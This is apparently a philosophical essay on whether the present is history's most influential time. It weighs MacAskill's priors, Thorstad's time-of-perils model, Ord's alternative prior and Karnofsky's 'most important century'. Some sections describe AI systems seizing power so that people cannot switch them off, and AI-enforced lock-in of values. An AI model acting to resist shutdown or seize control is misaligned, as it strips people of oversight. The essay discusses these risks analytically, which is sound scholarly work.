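Two additions to the asteroid story show how much this matters. First, a cheap probe could reach the asteroid and measure it this year, and the next chance will be in 2060. Second, people will begin to settle other star systems in the year 9000, and a unit of effort will then do more good than it ever could have done on the asteroid. (MacAskill's post includes the start of such settlement among possible future hinges. If most people at that time care little about returns that take thousands of years to arrive, a longtermist could buy enormous influence cheaply.)

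In this story, the most influential time in all of history is the year 9000. The most influential time in the next thousand years is 2150 to 2180, and the most influential in the next twenty is this year. All three statements are true, but they support different decisions. A donor whose fund could last until 2150 should probably save, while one who can't count on the fund lasting beyond 2046 should pay for the probe.

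Someone deciding what to do only needs to consider times to which they can pass resources. This excludes the past, though the past may still provide evidence about what makes a time influential. It also excludes the very distant future if no fund or movement could last that long. Greg Lewis raised this point in a comment on the post, and MacAskill accepted that it is the right test for action. He kept the wider comparison partly because some views of AI imply claims about all of history. If the first superintelligent system will decide everything that follows, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it might, then the time of its arrival is the most important ever, and a reader who can't believe that must also doubt their account. MacAskill also warned against being certain that resources can't be passed on for more than a thousand years. A fund that grew for that long might own a significant share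 of the world's wealth, so even a small chance of success could matter a lot.

How long saved money keeps serving its purpose depends on the people who later control it as well as on interest rates. One commenter on the post gave the example of the Ford Foundation, which now promotes goals quite different from Henry Ford's. From the founder's point of view, a fund like that may have passed nothing on, even though it kept its money. If David's endowment would still serve its purpose in 2040 but probably not in 2140, he should compare this year with 2040 and the decades around it. He can ignore the 2150s, even if they turn out to be the best time in the millennium to act.

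### Direct work and investment

Influentialness depends on a distinction between direct work and investment, and Mogensen doubts that MacAskill has drawn one. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. Mogensen raises two similar cases, spending money to increase their number and using one's time to give existing altruists more influence. Both seem to be investment too, but MacAskill states no rule that would make them so. MacAskill also suggests that people in 1600 may have had a good opportunity to shape the values of their age, for instance through religious institutions, and he treats this as direct work. Persuading people to abolish judicial torture would then be direct work, while persuading them to become altruists would be investment. This isn't strictly contradictory, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to draw the line there.

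Longtermists can't use the natural distinction between direct work and investment, which is that direct work produces its benefits soon and investment much later. They judge actions mainly by their effects on the far future, so nearly everything they do would count as investment, including research to prevent an AI catastrophe. The definition alone would then imply that they should invest. MacAskill treats whether to invest as an open question, which depends on how influential the present is.

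Readers of the 2019 post noticed the difficulty. One called reducing the risk of extinction "the mother of all punting strategies", since it leaves every other decision to later generations. Another suggested distinguishing it from passing resources on, because preventing extinction helps all later generations in a similar way, whereas passing resources on works mainly through the people alive at the most influential times. MacAskill agreed that the distinction between direct action and punting was not as crisp as he would like, and said that spreading a religion or building a movement is nearly always a mixture of the two.

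It might work better to distinguish investment from direct work by who decides what the resources are for than by when the benefits arrive. An investment leaves that decision to someone later, while direct work settles it now. Building the asteroid engine in 2160 is then direct work, even though it saves nobody for 340 years, and an endowment is an investment. Training young researchers falls in between, because they will choose their own projects but within a field the donor has picked. The line is still blurred, but longtermists' work can count as direct even when its benefits are far in the future.

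Mogensen raises a second problem, about whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that the probabilities in the definition are ours, but he also says that people in the past were less influential because they knew less. If we use our own beliefs, their ignorance and moral mistakes make them less likely to choose the best option but don't reduce the good they could have done. Mogensen offers a solution, which he credits to an anonymous referee and Ben Eggleston. We use people's own beliefs to work out what they would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, and our beliefs to judge how good that choice was. The hunter-gatherer then counts as less influential, as MacAskill wants, because even with the best intentions she would not have found the action that mattered. But influentialness now measures the good people would do if they tried, and no longer strictly the good they could do.

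The comparison between times is also ambiguous. Suppose a unit of direct work and a unit of investment each did 1 unit of good in 1600 and each do 10 today. The present is then ten times as influential as 1600 if we measure direct work alone, but equally influential if we measure the advantage of direct work over investment, which is zero in both times. Someone deciding whether to spend or invest this year needs to know that advantage, but Mogensen thinks MacAskill's reasoning relies on the value of direct work alone.

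These objections matter more for ranking centuries than for choosing between grants. To say that 1970 was more influential than 1600, we need a general rule for sorting everything anyone might have done into direct work and investment, and nobody has supplied a precise one. A foundation doesn't need such a rule to choose between grants. Suppose Maria and David are offered a programme to train AI safety researchers, which she calls direct work and he calls investment. They still have to estimate how much good it would do compared with her campaign for a law and with leaving the same money in his endowment until 2040, and the label doesn't affect either estimate.

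## Whether AI could settle the long-run future

Changing how the transition to advanced AI turns out will influence the far future only if the result lasts, and most results don't. A war or an invention can greatly change the next few decades, but later events push the world in other directions until the original change hardly matters. Advanced AI might have lasting effects by killing everyone or permanently taking control away from people, or by giving some group the means to keep its values in force indefinitely.

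### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Human extinction would be permanent because nobody would be left to reverse it. For humans to lose control permanently, developers would have to build AI systems whose goals conflict with what people want, and those systems would have to become so capable that nobody could switch them off. Power is useful for almost any goal, so such systems would have a reason to stop people from regaining control. They could then go on running the world, whether or not humans survived.

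MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, argues that even extinction would change the far future less than people assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a technological civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply only about a 25% chance that our part of the universe would stay empty after our extinction. If the replacements would be as good as we would have been, preventing extinction is worth about 75% less to a longtermist than it first appears. These probabilities are guesses, and they make no difference to someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

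Some kind of civilisation would probably also follow an AI takeover, so preventing a takeover improves the far future only if a civilisation run by people would be better than one run by machines. Most readers will think it would be. MacAskill points out that this judgement assumes we can compare the long-run value of different civilisations. It is then hard to insist that we can't compare, for example, a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. We may still be much less sure which of those would be better, and that uncertainty reduces the value of trying to change the outcome.

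### How AI could keep values in force

Rulers have often wanted to make their social order permanent. They failed partly because they died, their successors disagreed with them, and their officials had aims of their own. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of civilisation, such as who rules or which values guide it, is very hard to change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) explain how AI could cause lock-in. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, people could set up an institution that pursued almost any goals they chose for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

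The founders would begin by storing their goals. A written constitution leaves gaps, and once its writers die, nobody can ask them what they think about a new technology. An AI system that had learned the founders' views in detail could answer such questions centuries later. The institution would keep many copies of the system, compare them regularly, and correct any copy that differed from the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of an error in a given bit between checks, the chance that most copies have that bit wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. The institution would also store the copies far apart so that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

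An institution trying to settle the long-run future would need loyal staff. Today's rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may turn against them, but AI systems could do those jobs. Making those systems loyal would require solving the alignment problem, which nobody has done yet. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution's founders would need to solve only a fairly easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough. An institution that already dominated the world could also ban rival systems, which would let it use slow and wasteful methods to make its own systems safe.

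The systems' goals would also have to stay the same as they learned. People's values seem hard to separate from the rest of what they know, and if that is true of AI as well, new knowledge might change its goals. To guard against this, the institution could restart the original system whenever a difficult case arose, describe the case to several copies in different ways, and compare their verdicts. Less experienced copies could supervise the more experienced ones. If some argument kept changing the systems' minds, the institution could prevent them from hearing it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and all development of new technology.

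Finally, the institution would have to survive attack. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with unchallenged military and economic power, which it could use to watch everyone else closely and prevent them from building dangerous weapons or a rival institution. On these assumptions, they think little except an alien civilisation or the eventual end of usable energy could stop it.

They stress that they are arguing about what is feasible, and they say much less about what is likely. They are most confident about storing goals and fighting off threats. They are less sure about alignment and drift, where they know of no credible objection to complete stability but can't rule out every cause of change. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They also acknowledge that hardly anyone might want to create an institution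 they couldn't later change. And people who reflect for long enough might all reach similar conclusions about what is good, in which case it might matter much less who was in charge at the start.

MacAskill goes further and argues that lasting effects of this kind are fairly likely. He assumes that we have a reasonable chance of seeing AGI in our lifetimes and that it would make technology advance explosively. One country or alliance would then probably become far stronger than the rest. Leaders who no longer aged would have selfish reasons to keep power. They could design new beings, whether AI systems or children, to approve of the regime, and would then not need to spy on them. If star systems turned out to be easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first could keep them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a related possibility, which he considers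 unlikely, that AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

He expects that about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction and AI takeover. He says he isn't confident the events he describes will happen.

In Forethought's essay, MacAskill adds that rulers wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and use those twenty to gain forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would last about 10,000 years. But if each stage had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all ten would be 35%. For the process to continue indefinitely, each stage would have to be both longer and safer than the one before.

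### How long institutions and values have lasted

History gives some support to Garfinkel's doubts about lock-in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Finnveden and colleagues reply that such failures came mainly from foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and new technologies that favoured new values. If AGI removed those causes, past failures would be weak evidence of what would follow. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in a slot.

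It is unclear how much each cause contributed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg found, in an analysis not yet published in full when Finnveden and colleagues cited it, that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. Both could be right, because coups, revolts and invasions may remove most dictators long before old age would, while a regime that avoids all three still has to survive a change of leader. Ending ageing would therefore do little by itself to produce lock-in, which requires AI to remove nearly every source of instability at about the same time.

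Some attempts to shape the future have had long-lasting effects. Between 1209 and 1229 Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Destroying a set of values for good seems to be easier than preserving one. Writing, an earlier technology for storing information, has already made some influence last longer. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world far more than anyone who lived before writing. The US Constitution has helped to preserve liberal values, in a changed but recognisable form, for more than two centuries. MacAskill suggests that its framers may even turn out to have shaped the very long run, if the United States develops superintelligence first and founds AI-run institutions on those values. Even so, nobody in 1787 could have foreseen their work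 lasting in that way.

A list like this can't show how often values persist, because people remember the religions and constitutions that survived and forget most of those that failed. A fair count would start with all the attempts made at some date and count how many were still in force later. Researchers also look for persistence by comparing places, such as by checking whether districts that had different institutions centuries ago still differ today. Neighbouring districts resemble each other for many reasons, so several hundred of them may amount to only a few independent cases. A standard statistical test that ignores this will often indicate a lasting effect when the pattern is a coincidence.

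Even from a perfect record of the past few centuries, we could learn little about the next few million years. An institution with a 0.2% chance of ending each year has about a 60% chance of surviving for 250 years, but practically no chance of surviving for 100,000. If it has survived for 250 years, we can't tell from that whether its yearly risk is 0.2% or a thousandth of that. History is good evidence that plans for the distant future rarely worked with the tools people had. The claim that AGI would change this depends on the engineering argument, which nobody has been able to test.

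### Karnofsky's "most important century"

In his 2021 "most important century" blog post series, Holden Karnofsky used these ideas to argue that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity. The argument's main premises are easier to assess separately.

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Advanced technology could lead to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy and lasts a very long time, and that could be wonderful, terrible or anything in between. | Importance |
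| AI that automates science and technology would bring that future about quickly once it existed. | Importance |
| The outcome of the transition would persist. | Importance |
| People will probably develop such AI this century. | Timing |
| People alive this century can find actions that improve the outcome. | Timing |

Karnofsky supports the second premise with a simple model of economic history. For most of the past, more resources allowed the population to grow, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more resources. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra resources began to make people richer instead of increasing the population. AI systems that could do research would restore it, because more resources could be used to build more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. In standard growth models, productivity then rises towards infinity within the century,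 although in practice it would run into physical limits. The premise describes how fast things would change after such AI arrived. People easily mistake it for a claim about when that will happen, but it would be just as true if such AI arrived in 2300.

Only the fourth premise forecasts when such AI will arrive, and only loosely. In the roadmap to the "most important century" series, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds. A donor could accept the whole argument and still save for decades before spending, as with Parfit's "next few centuries".

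Karnofsky is unsure of the fifth premise. He writes that many of the things we could do might make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to tell which. So he ends with a "Call to Vigilance" and advises against rushing to act. He wants people to do whatever is robustly good today and otherwise put themselves in a better position to act when the time comes. David could cite this advice in support of his endowment, as could Maria for any safety research that is already clearly useful.

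In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky considers the premise about persistence one of the weakest points in his argument. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their own societies. Military competition may remain, because even a government with complete control at home could be attacked from abroad. It would end if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers divided up space by treaty, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. If it continued, the result might still be predictable, with the hardest-working and most aggressive beings taking over most of the galaxy.

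Karnofsky argues that most of his case holds even without lock-in, since this would still be humanity's last chance to shape the move from a world run by people to one run by something else. That is a good reason to pay attention to AI. But if unpredictable events kept reshaping society for billions of years afterwards, nearly all the people longtermists count would live in a world that our choices had not predictably improved. His better reply is that this century could decide whether the future becomes fixed or open. Someone who kept it open would have a lasting effect without locking in any values, apart from whatever safeguards openness required.

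### Why a high risk is not enough

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that on a natural set of assumptions such a high figure is no reason to spend on reducing the risk, though most people would take it to be a strong one.

He starts from a model of Ord's in which every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

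v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4v, because humanity probably won't last long. If the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999v.

Now suppose we remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r) ÷ r for everything after it, which adds up to v ÷ r. So we have

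gain = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

Removing a tenth of the risk r is worth the same whether r is high or low. If r is 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, and survival is worth 5v, so we gain 0.1v. If r is 2%, the chance of survival rises by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so we again gain 0.1v. A higher risk gives us more to prevent but also shortens the future we are protecting, and the two effects cancel exactly.

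The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v, so reducing this century's risk by the same two percentage points is worth 200v. The astronomer Carl Sagan called a limited period of high risk, followed by lasting safety for those who survive it, a "time of perils". The table gives the gain from removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% per century until the time of perils ends. The first row follows from Thorstad's formula, and the others are his own figures.

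| Length of the time of perils | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The time of perils has to be short, and the safety afterwards has to be almost complete. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces that risk every day for a year. The first should make a great effort to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever he does about today's risk, and might as well enjoy the time he has.

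These figures greatly affect the comparison between AI work and bednets. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $1 billion would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. With ten billion people in each century and a constant 20% risk, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives, so the money would save 500,000 lives in expectation, or 0.05 per $100. That is only twice what bednets achieve. If the risk falls to 0.01% after this century, surviving is worth 100 trillion lives, and the estimate returns to 100 lives per $100. Without a time of perils, AI work may still be a good use of money, but it loses the enormous advantage that longtermists claim for it.

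A future that keeps getting better would recover some of this advantage. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the gain from removing a tenth of a constant 20% risk rises from 0.1v to 0.5v. If value grows with the cube of that number, as it might if humanity expanded through space in every direction, the gain rises to 60.5v. Thorstad doubts that such expansion will start soon enough to matter. MacAskill, who expects AI to speed up technology enormously, thinks expansion might begin surprisingly soon after AGI, so anyone who shares his view of AI has less reason to share Thorstad's doubt.

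### Whether AI would end the time of perils

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the "time of perils", a period of high extinction risk, to be short, and finds them all weak. Humanity might grow wiser, but nobody has explained how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of thousands. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that richer societies might spend more on safety, but in his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the people most worried about extinction expect it to come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but Ord puts natural risks at only one in 10,000 over the next century, and an AI system that had taken over the Earth could presumably reach other planets too.

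Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself will bring lasting safety, because he thinks it raises too many issues for a single paper. This is a serious omission for anyone deciding about AI, since the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would provide the lasting safety the argument needs. A later risk of 0.01% per century means that humanity survives for about a million years on average, and they think their institution could last at least that long. It could prevent anyone from building weapons able to destroy civilisation, and protect people from natural disasters. Once it had made every important invention, it would no longer face unexpected new technologies.

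AI could also prolong the danger. People who think risk is high today usually point to the very destructive technologies that humans have invented. Nuclear weapons, for example, created a new danger in 1945 that no later invention has removed. Thorstad notes that future technologies are likely to be far more powerful, and MacAskill himself expects rapid progress to bring new threats, such as biological weapons that many people could make. If several countries had advanced AI and none dominated, they might go on threatening each other for centuries.

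AI seems a better candidate for ending the time of perils than wisdom, wealth or space travel, because it might reduce many risks at once and do so quickly. It would do that only if people solved alignment and either concentrated power or reached lasting agreements, and it would be rash to count on both conditions being met. But the argument doesn't require much confidence. If there is a 10% chance that AI brings the risk down to 0.01% after this century, and otherwise it stays at 20%, removing a tenth of this century's risk gains about 20v in expectation, which is 200 times as much as in the model with constant risk.

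The value of this safety depends on who provides it. A regime strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also block every reform. If it were cruel, later centuries might be worth much less than v, Thorstad's term for the value of an ordinary century. They might even be worse than nothing, in which case surviving to reach them would be no gain. For a longtermist, reducing the risk of extinction is therefore partly the same project as influencing which values become permanent.

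Living in a time of perils also wouldn't settle which part of it is the best time to act. Suppose the risk is 10% in each of the next two decades and close to zero afterwards, giving humanity an 81% chance of survival. Removing a tenth of either decade's risk raises that chance to 81.9%. So Maria is right to spend the money now if it will remove a larger share of the risk in the first decade than it could in the second. David is right to wait if the reverse is true, even though there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive to spend it.

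## The argument that we are unlikely to live at the most influential time

The claims that we live in a time of perils and that AI will soon determine the long-run future each imply that people alive today have an exceptional place in history. MacAskill argued in 2020 that this is extremely improbable before we look at the evidence, and that the evidence then available was far too weak to overcome that improbability. Other philosophers and effective altruists have disputed nearly every step of his argument, and MacAskill has since become much more willing to believe that the present is special.

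### A very low starting probability

A prior is the probability we give a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. MacAskill sets his using the self-sampling assumption, a principle named by Nick Bostrom. Under this assumption, you should start by treating yourself as a random pick from everyone who ever lives within any given possible world. For example, about 5.4 million people live in Scotland, so someone who knows only that she is one of them should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest.

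To apply this to influence, MacAskill estimates how many people are still to come. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, that makes ten thousand trillion people. If humans also settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars in similar numbers, the total would be about a trillion trillion. Your prior chance of being among the million most influential people would then be

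10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. MacAskill compares this to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million, roughly that of winning a lottery.

Evidence can raise a low prior. We measure its strength by its Bayes factor, which is how many times likelier we would be to see the evidence if the claim were true than if it were false:

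odds after the evidence = Bayes factor × odds before it

Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for a time of perils or for lock-in were informal, and few outside critics had examined them. MacAskill couldn't see why they should carry much more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

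### Why he calls the claim "fishy"

We are often right to believe very improbable things. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal them out, the chance of getting that exact sequence is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but you don't doubt that you got it. Suppose instead that the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce this sequence as any other, but you would conclude that nobody had shuffled it. Even if you had thought there was only a one in a million chance that the pack was unshuffled, that is a far better explanation than luck.

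MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it is improbable and a fairly plausible rival explanation would account for the same evidence. For the claim that we live at the most influential time, the rival explanation is that we have reasoned badly, perhaps because events around us seem more vivid than distant ones, or because we want people to take extinction more seriously. Someone who concluded that they lived in the 1,047th most influential century would not have the same reason to suspect a mistake.

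*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quantifies this suspicion. Suppose people living at the most influential time would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it. People at other times might have such evidence too, such as during the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars. If that happened in just one of the last hundred centuries, the false-alarm rate is 1%, and the Bayes factor is at most 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. A factor of ten million would require evidence that would appear in no more than one in ten million ordinary times.

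In the post, MacAskill also considered a stranger explanation, that we are living in a computer simulation. Our descendants might run many simulations of history's turning points, so people who seem to live at one should be more suspicious than others that they are simulated. He preferred the ordinary explanation that some of the arguments are weak. Carl Shulman replied in a comment that the people at the real turning point would still have most of the influence, unless there were so many simulations that they contained most of the value in history.

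### The inference against superintelligence

MacAskill argues that some people's views about AI commit them to the claim that ours is the most influential time ever, so they can't settle for the smaller claim that it is enormously influential. On the account he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an AI system improves its own intelligence until, perhaps within weeks, it surpasses all of humanity combined. Its goals, or the goals of whoever controls it, then determine how all the resources in the reachable universe are used. If this will happen soon and we can affect it, we are at the most influential time there will ever be. MacAskill therefore argues that anyone who finds that conclusion too improbable must also reject the account of superintelligence that leads to it.

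The logic is valid, but the conclusion depends on several premises, and a sceptic can reject any of them. Someone might accept that the first superintelligence will decide everything afterwards and still think it is centuries away. Someone else might expect it in 2035 but believe that nobody outside a few companies can affect its goals, so a donor would have little influence over a decisive event. A low prior for being influential makes it less likely that all the premises are true together, but it doesn't show that the claim about superintelligence is the one to reject.

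On the strongest version of the importance claim, the AI transition settles the long-run future, so anyone able to change its outcome at that time has extraordinary leverage. Weaker versions do not imply this. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as electricity or the industrial revolution can accept MacAskill's entire argument, because later generations might have equally good chances to improve the world. Even the strongest version makes the *present* pivotal only if the transition is near or useful preparation has to start now.

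### When we don't know how many people will live

MacAskill's prior depends on the claim that an astronomical number of people will live after us. Mogensen objects to this wording, since anyone who knew the claim was true would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction. Mogensen suggests saying instead that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which could be true even if there is a serious chance that there will be very few.

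This change has a large effect on the prior. Let N be the number of people alive now or still to come, in millions. If we knew N, the self-sampling assumption would give us a 1/N chance of being among the million most influential of them. Since we don't know N, the prior is the average of 1/N over all possible values of N, weighted by their probabilities, which is written E(1/N). Using 1/E(N), the reciprocal of the expected population, would be a mistake, because the two can differ enormously.

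In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. To complete the example, suppose that otherwise a trillion trillion people will live.

| What happens | Probability | N, in millions | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| This generation is the last | 10% | 7,700 | about 0.00013 |
| A trillion trillion people live | 90% | 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

The expected population is dominated by the second row, so 1/E(N) is about 10⁻¹⁸. The average of 1/N is dominated by the first row:

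E(1/N) ≈ 0.1 × 0.00013 = 0.000013

That is about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher. Raising it to 10% requires a Bayes factor of about 8,600, which is still a great deal of evidence but far less than ten million.

MacAskill had already clarified in March 2020 that his prior applies to a combined claim, that we are at the most influential time and also have an enormous future ahead. Mogensen's calculation doesn't raise the probability of that combination, because the increase it finds comes entirely from futures in which humanity ends soon. So MacAskill can keep his figure if he applies it only to the combined claim. Oddly, though, if we learned that humanity would survive for a billion years, this prior would require us to become almost certain that our generation hadn't been especially influential, even though its efforts might be the reason humanity survived.

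A commenter on the 2019 post pointed out that much of the improbability comes from our living so early. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far. If a trillion trillion are to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. MacAskill has to accept that coincidence, since he assumes a vast future. If the most influential people also tend to live early, the chance that a given person among the first 100 billion is one of the million most influential is much higher, at 1 in 100,000.

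Some philosophers infer from how early we live that the future is probably short, which is known as the doomsday argument. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by accepting the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more people. He adds that we can accept this and still ask whether we are among the most influential people who will ever live. That is true, but a vast future in which early people have unusual influence is much less surprising once we accept that we are early.

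The same suspicion of exceptional positions also counts against saving. If invested money could grow for thousands of years, people alive now could do far more good by investing than almost anyone who comes after them. This doesn't contradict MacAskill, because he leaves investment out of his definition of influence. But a donor who rejects direct work because it would make our position too exceptional would have to reject a long-term fund for the same reason.

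### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord replied that the 2019 post's conclusion depends mostly on its prior, and that this prior is the wrong one. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen in a given century only if it hasn't happened already, so the chance of it happening in that century should fall as we look further ahead.

Ord illustrated this with a model in which every century has the same unknown chance of such an event, as long as none has happened yet. If we start by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession tells us what to expect after n centuries without one:

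chance in the next century = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values close to 0 or 1. After n centuries, it produces a chance of 1 ÷ (2n + 2), or 1 in 4,002. He also prefers counting people to counting centuries. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the coming century is about a twentieth of human history measured in lives. Counting this way raises the two chances to roughly 5% and 2.5%.

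MacAskill objected that Ord's rule concerns whether a decisive event will happen this century, whereas his own question was whether he is among the most influential people ever. If we applied the rule to strength, the first human would have had to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. In a world of exactly three people, the rule gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential, which add up to only 3/4 even though one of them must be. The results also depend on whether we start counting from the origin of our species, the first cities or the industrial revolution.

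Ord answered that he would use the rule only when the total number of people is unknown, or when an early event rules out later ones. For a lock-in, the missing quarter makes sense because it is the chance that none happens during those three lives. He also accepted that his own model, measured in centuries, gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would have lasted this long without a decisive event. He thought this counted against the prior but didn't quite rule it out.

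His broader criticism, which does not depend on Laplace's rule, is that MacAskill's method implies that extinction or lock-in this century is almost impossible. The original version of the post assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years. If the risk were the same in every century, it would have to be about one in a billion, which is hard to believe of a world with nuclear weapons.

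A donor can give weight to both priors without deciding who is right. If they give Ord's 5% a weight of one tenth and MacAskill's tiny prior the rest, they start at about 0.5%, and a Bayes factor of 22 is enough to raise that to 10%. MacAskill's conclusion therefore requires near certainty about how to choose a prior, and the two philosophers' disagreement is a good reason not to be certain. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserve somewhat more weight, but he thought we should get this from evidence about our situation and not build it into the prior.

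### Rapid growth and life on one planet

Two facts support the hinge claim. The first is economic and technological growth, which MacAskill considers the best argument for it. He puts world growth at about 3.5% a year. Even 2% growth can't last long by the standards of human history, because after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10¹⁹ times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. Fast growth may also bring us sooner to whichever technologies prove decisive.

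He writes that if there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, we should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. Spread evenly, that is 0.1% per century. In 2019, after considering such arguments, MacAskill estimated a 0.1% to 1% chance that this century is the most influential ever, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable".

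This is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's claim that informal arguments can't move us far from a tiny prior. Suppose ten billion people live in each century, or a trillion over those 10,000 years. Giving that period a 10% chance of containing the million most influential people raises a typical person's chance of being one of them to about one in ten million. That is a hundred billion times the figure he started with, and it follows from a growth argument that takes only a few sentences. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* says it is unfortunate that the 2020 paper doesn't give numbers for his prior and final estimate, which would have exposed this difficulty. Some of the remaining improbability is also harmless. Even in the most influential century, only one person in 10,000 could be among the top million, and a foundation with $50 million already knows that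 it isn't typical.

The other fact is that everyone lives on one planet. A single disaster could reach us all, and the population is small compared with that of a civilisation spread across many stars. Anyone can also communicate with almost anyone else instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star system would take four years. MacAskill thinks this should cause "a major update" towards the hinge claim, but he warns against overstating it. The yearly risk of a collision with a large asteroid is about one in a hundred million, and almost two thirds of Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from hostile superintelligence, against which other planets would offer little protection. We may also remain on Earth, or at least in the solar system, for tens of thousands of years.

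Fast growth and the fact that everyone lives on one planet are weak evidence about which decade is most influential. Growth may be just as fast in 2070, and people will presumably still live on one planet then. Rapid change can even reduce the influence of people who care about the far future, because their plans are more likely to fail when technology keeps changing the conditions they planned for.

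The base-rate argument is also much weaker if we compare decades, and only those to which a donor can pass money on. Any one decade in the next thousand years has a prior of 1 in 100 of being the best. If a fund can be relied on for only fifty years, the prior is 1 in 5. MacAskill still thinks it unlikely that today is the best time in the next millennium, and a prior of 1% supports him. But Maria's plan to spend within three years doesn't face an astronomically small prior, so she needs only ordinary evidence that this decade is better than the next few.

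### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that people's ability to do good with a given amount of resources has increased through history, mainly because they have learned more and gained better opportunities. Knowledge and opportunities should continue to grow, so the people we can pass our resources to will probably be more influential than we are.

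MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 who wants to improve the long-run future. This person would have believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium and that the sun went round the Earth. He couldn't have known about most existential risks, and couldn't have done anything about an asteroid even if he had known about it. He would also have thought slavery natural and torture acceptable, so he might well have spent his money on something we consider harmful. MacAskill would rather he had passed the money on to us.

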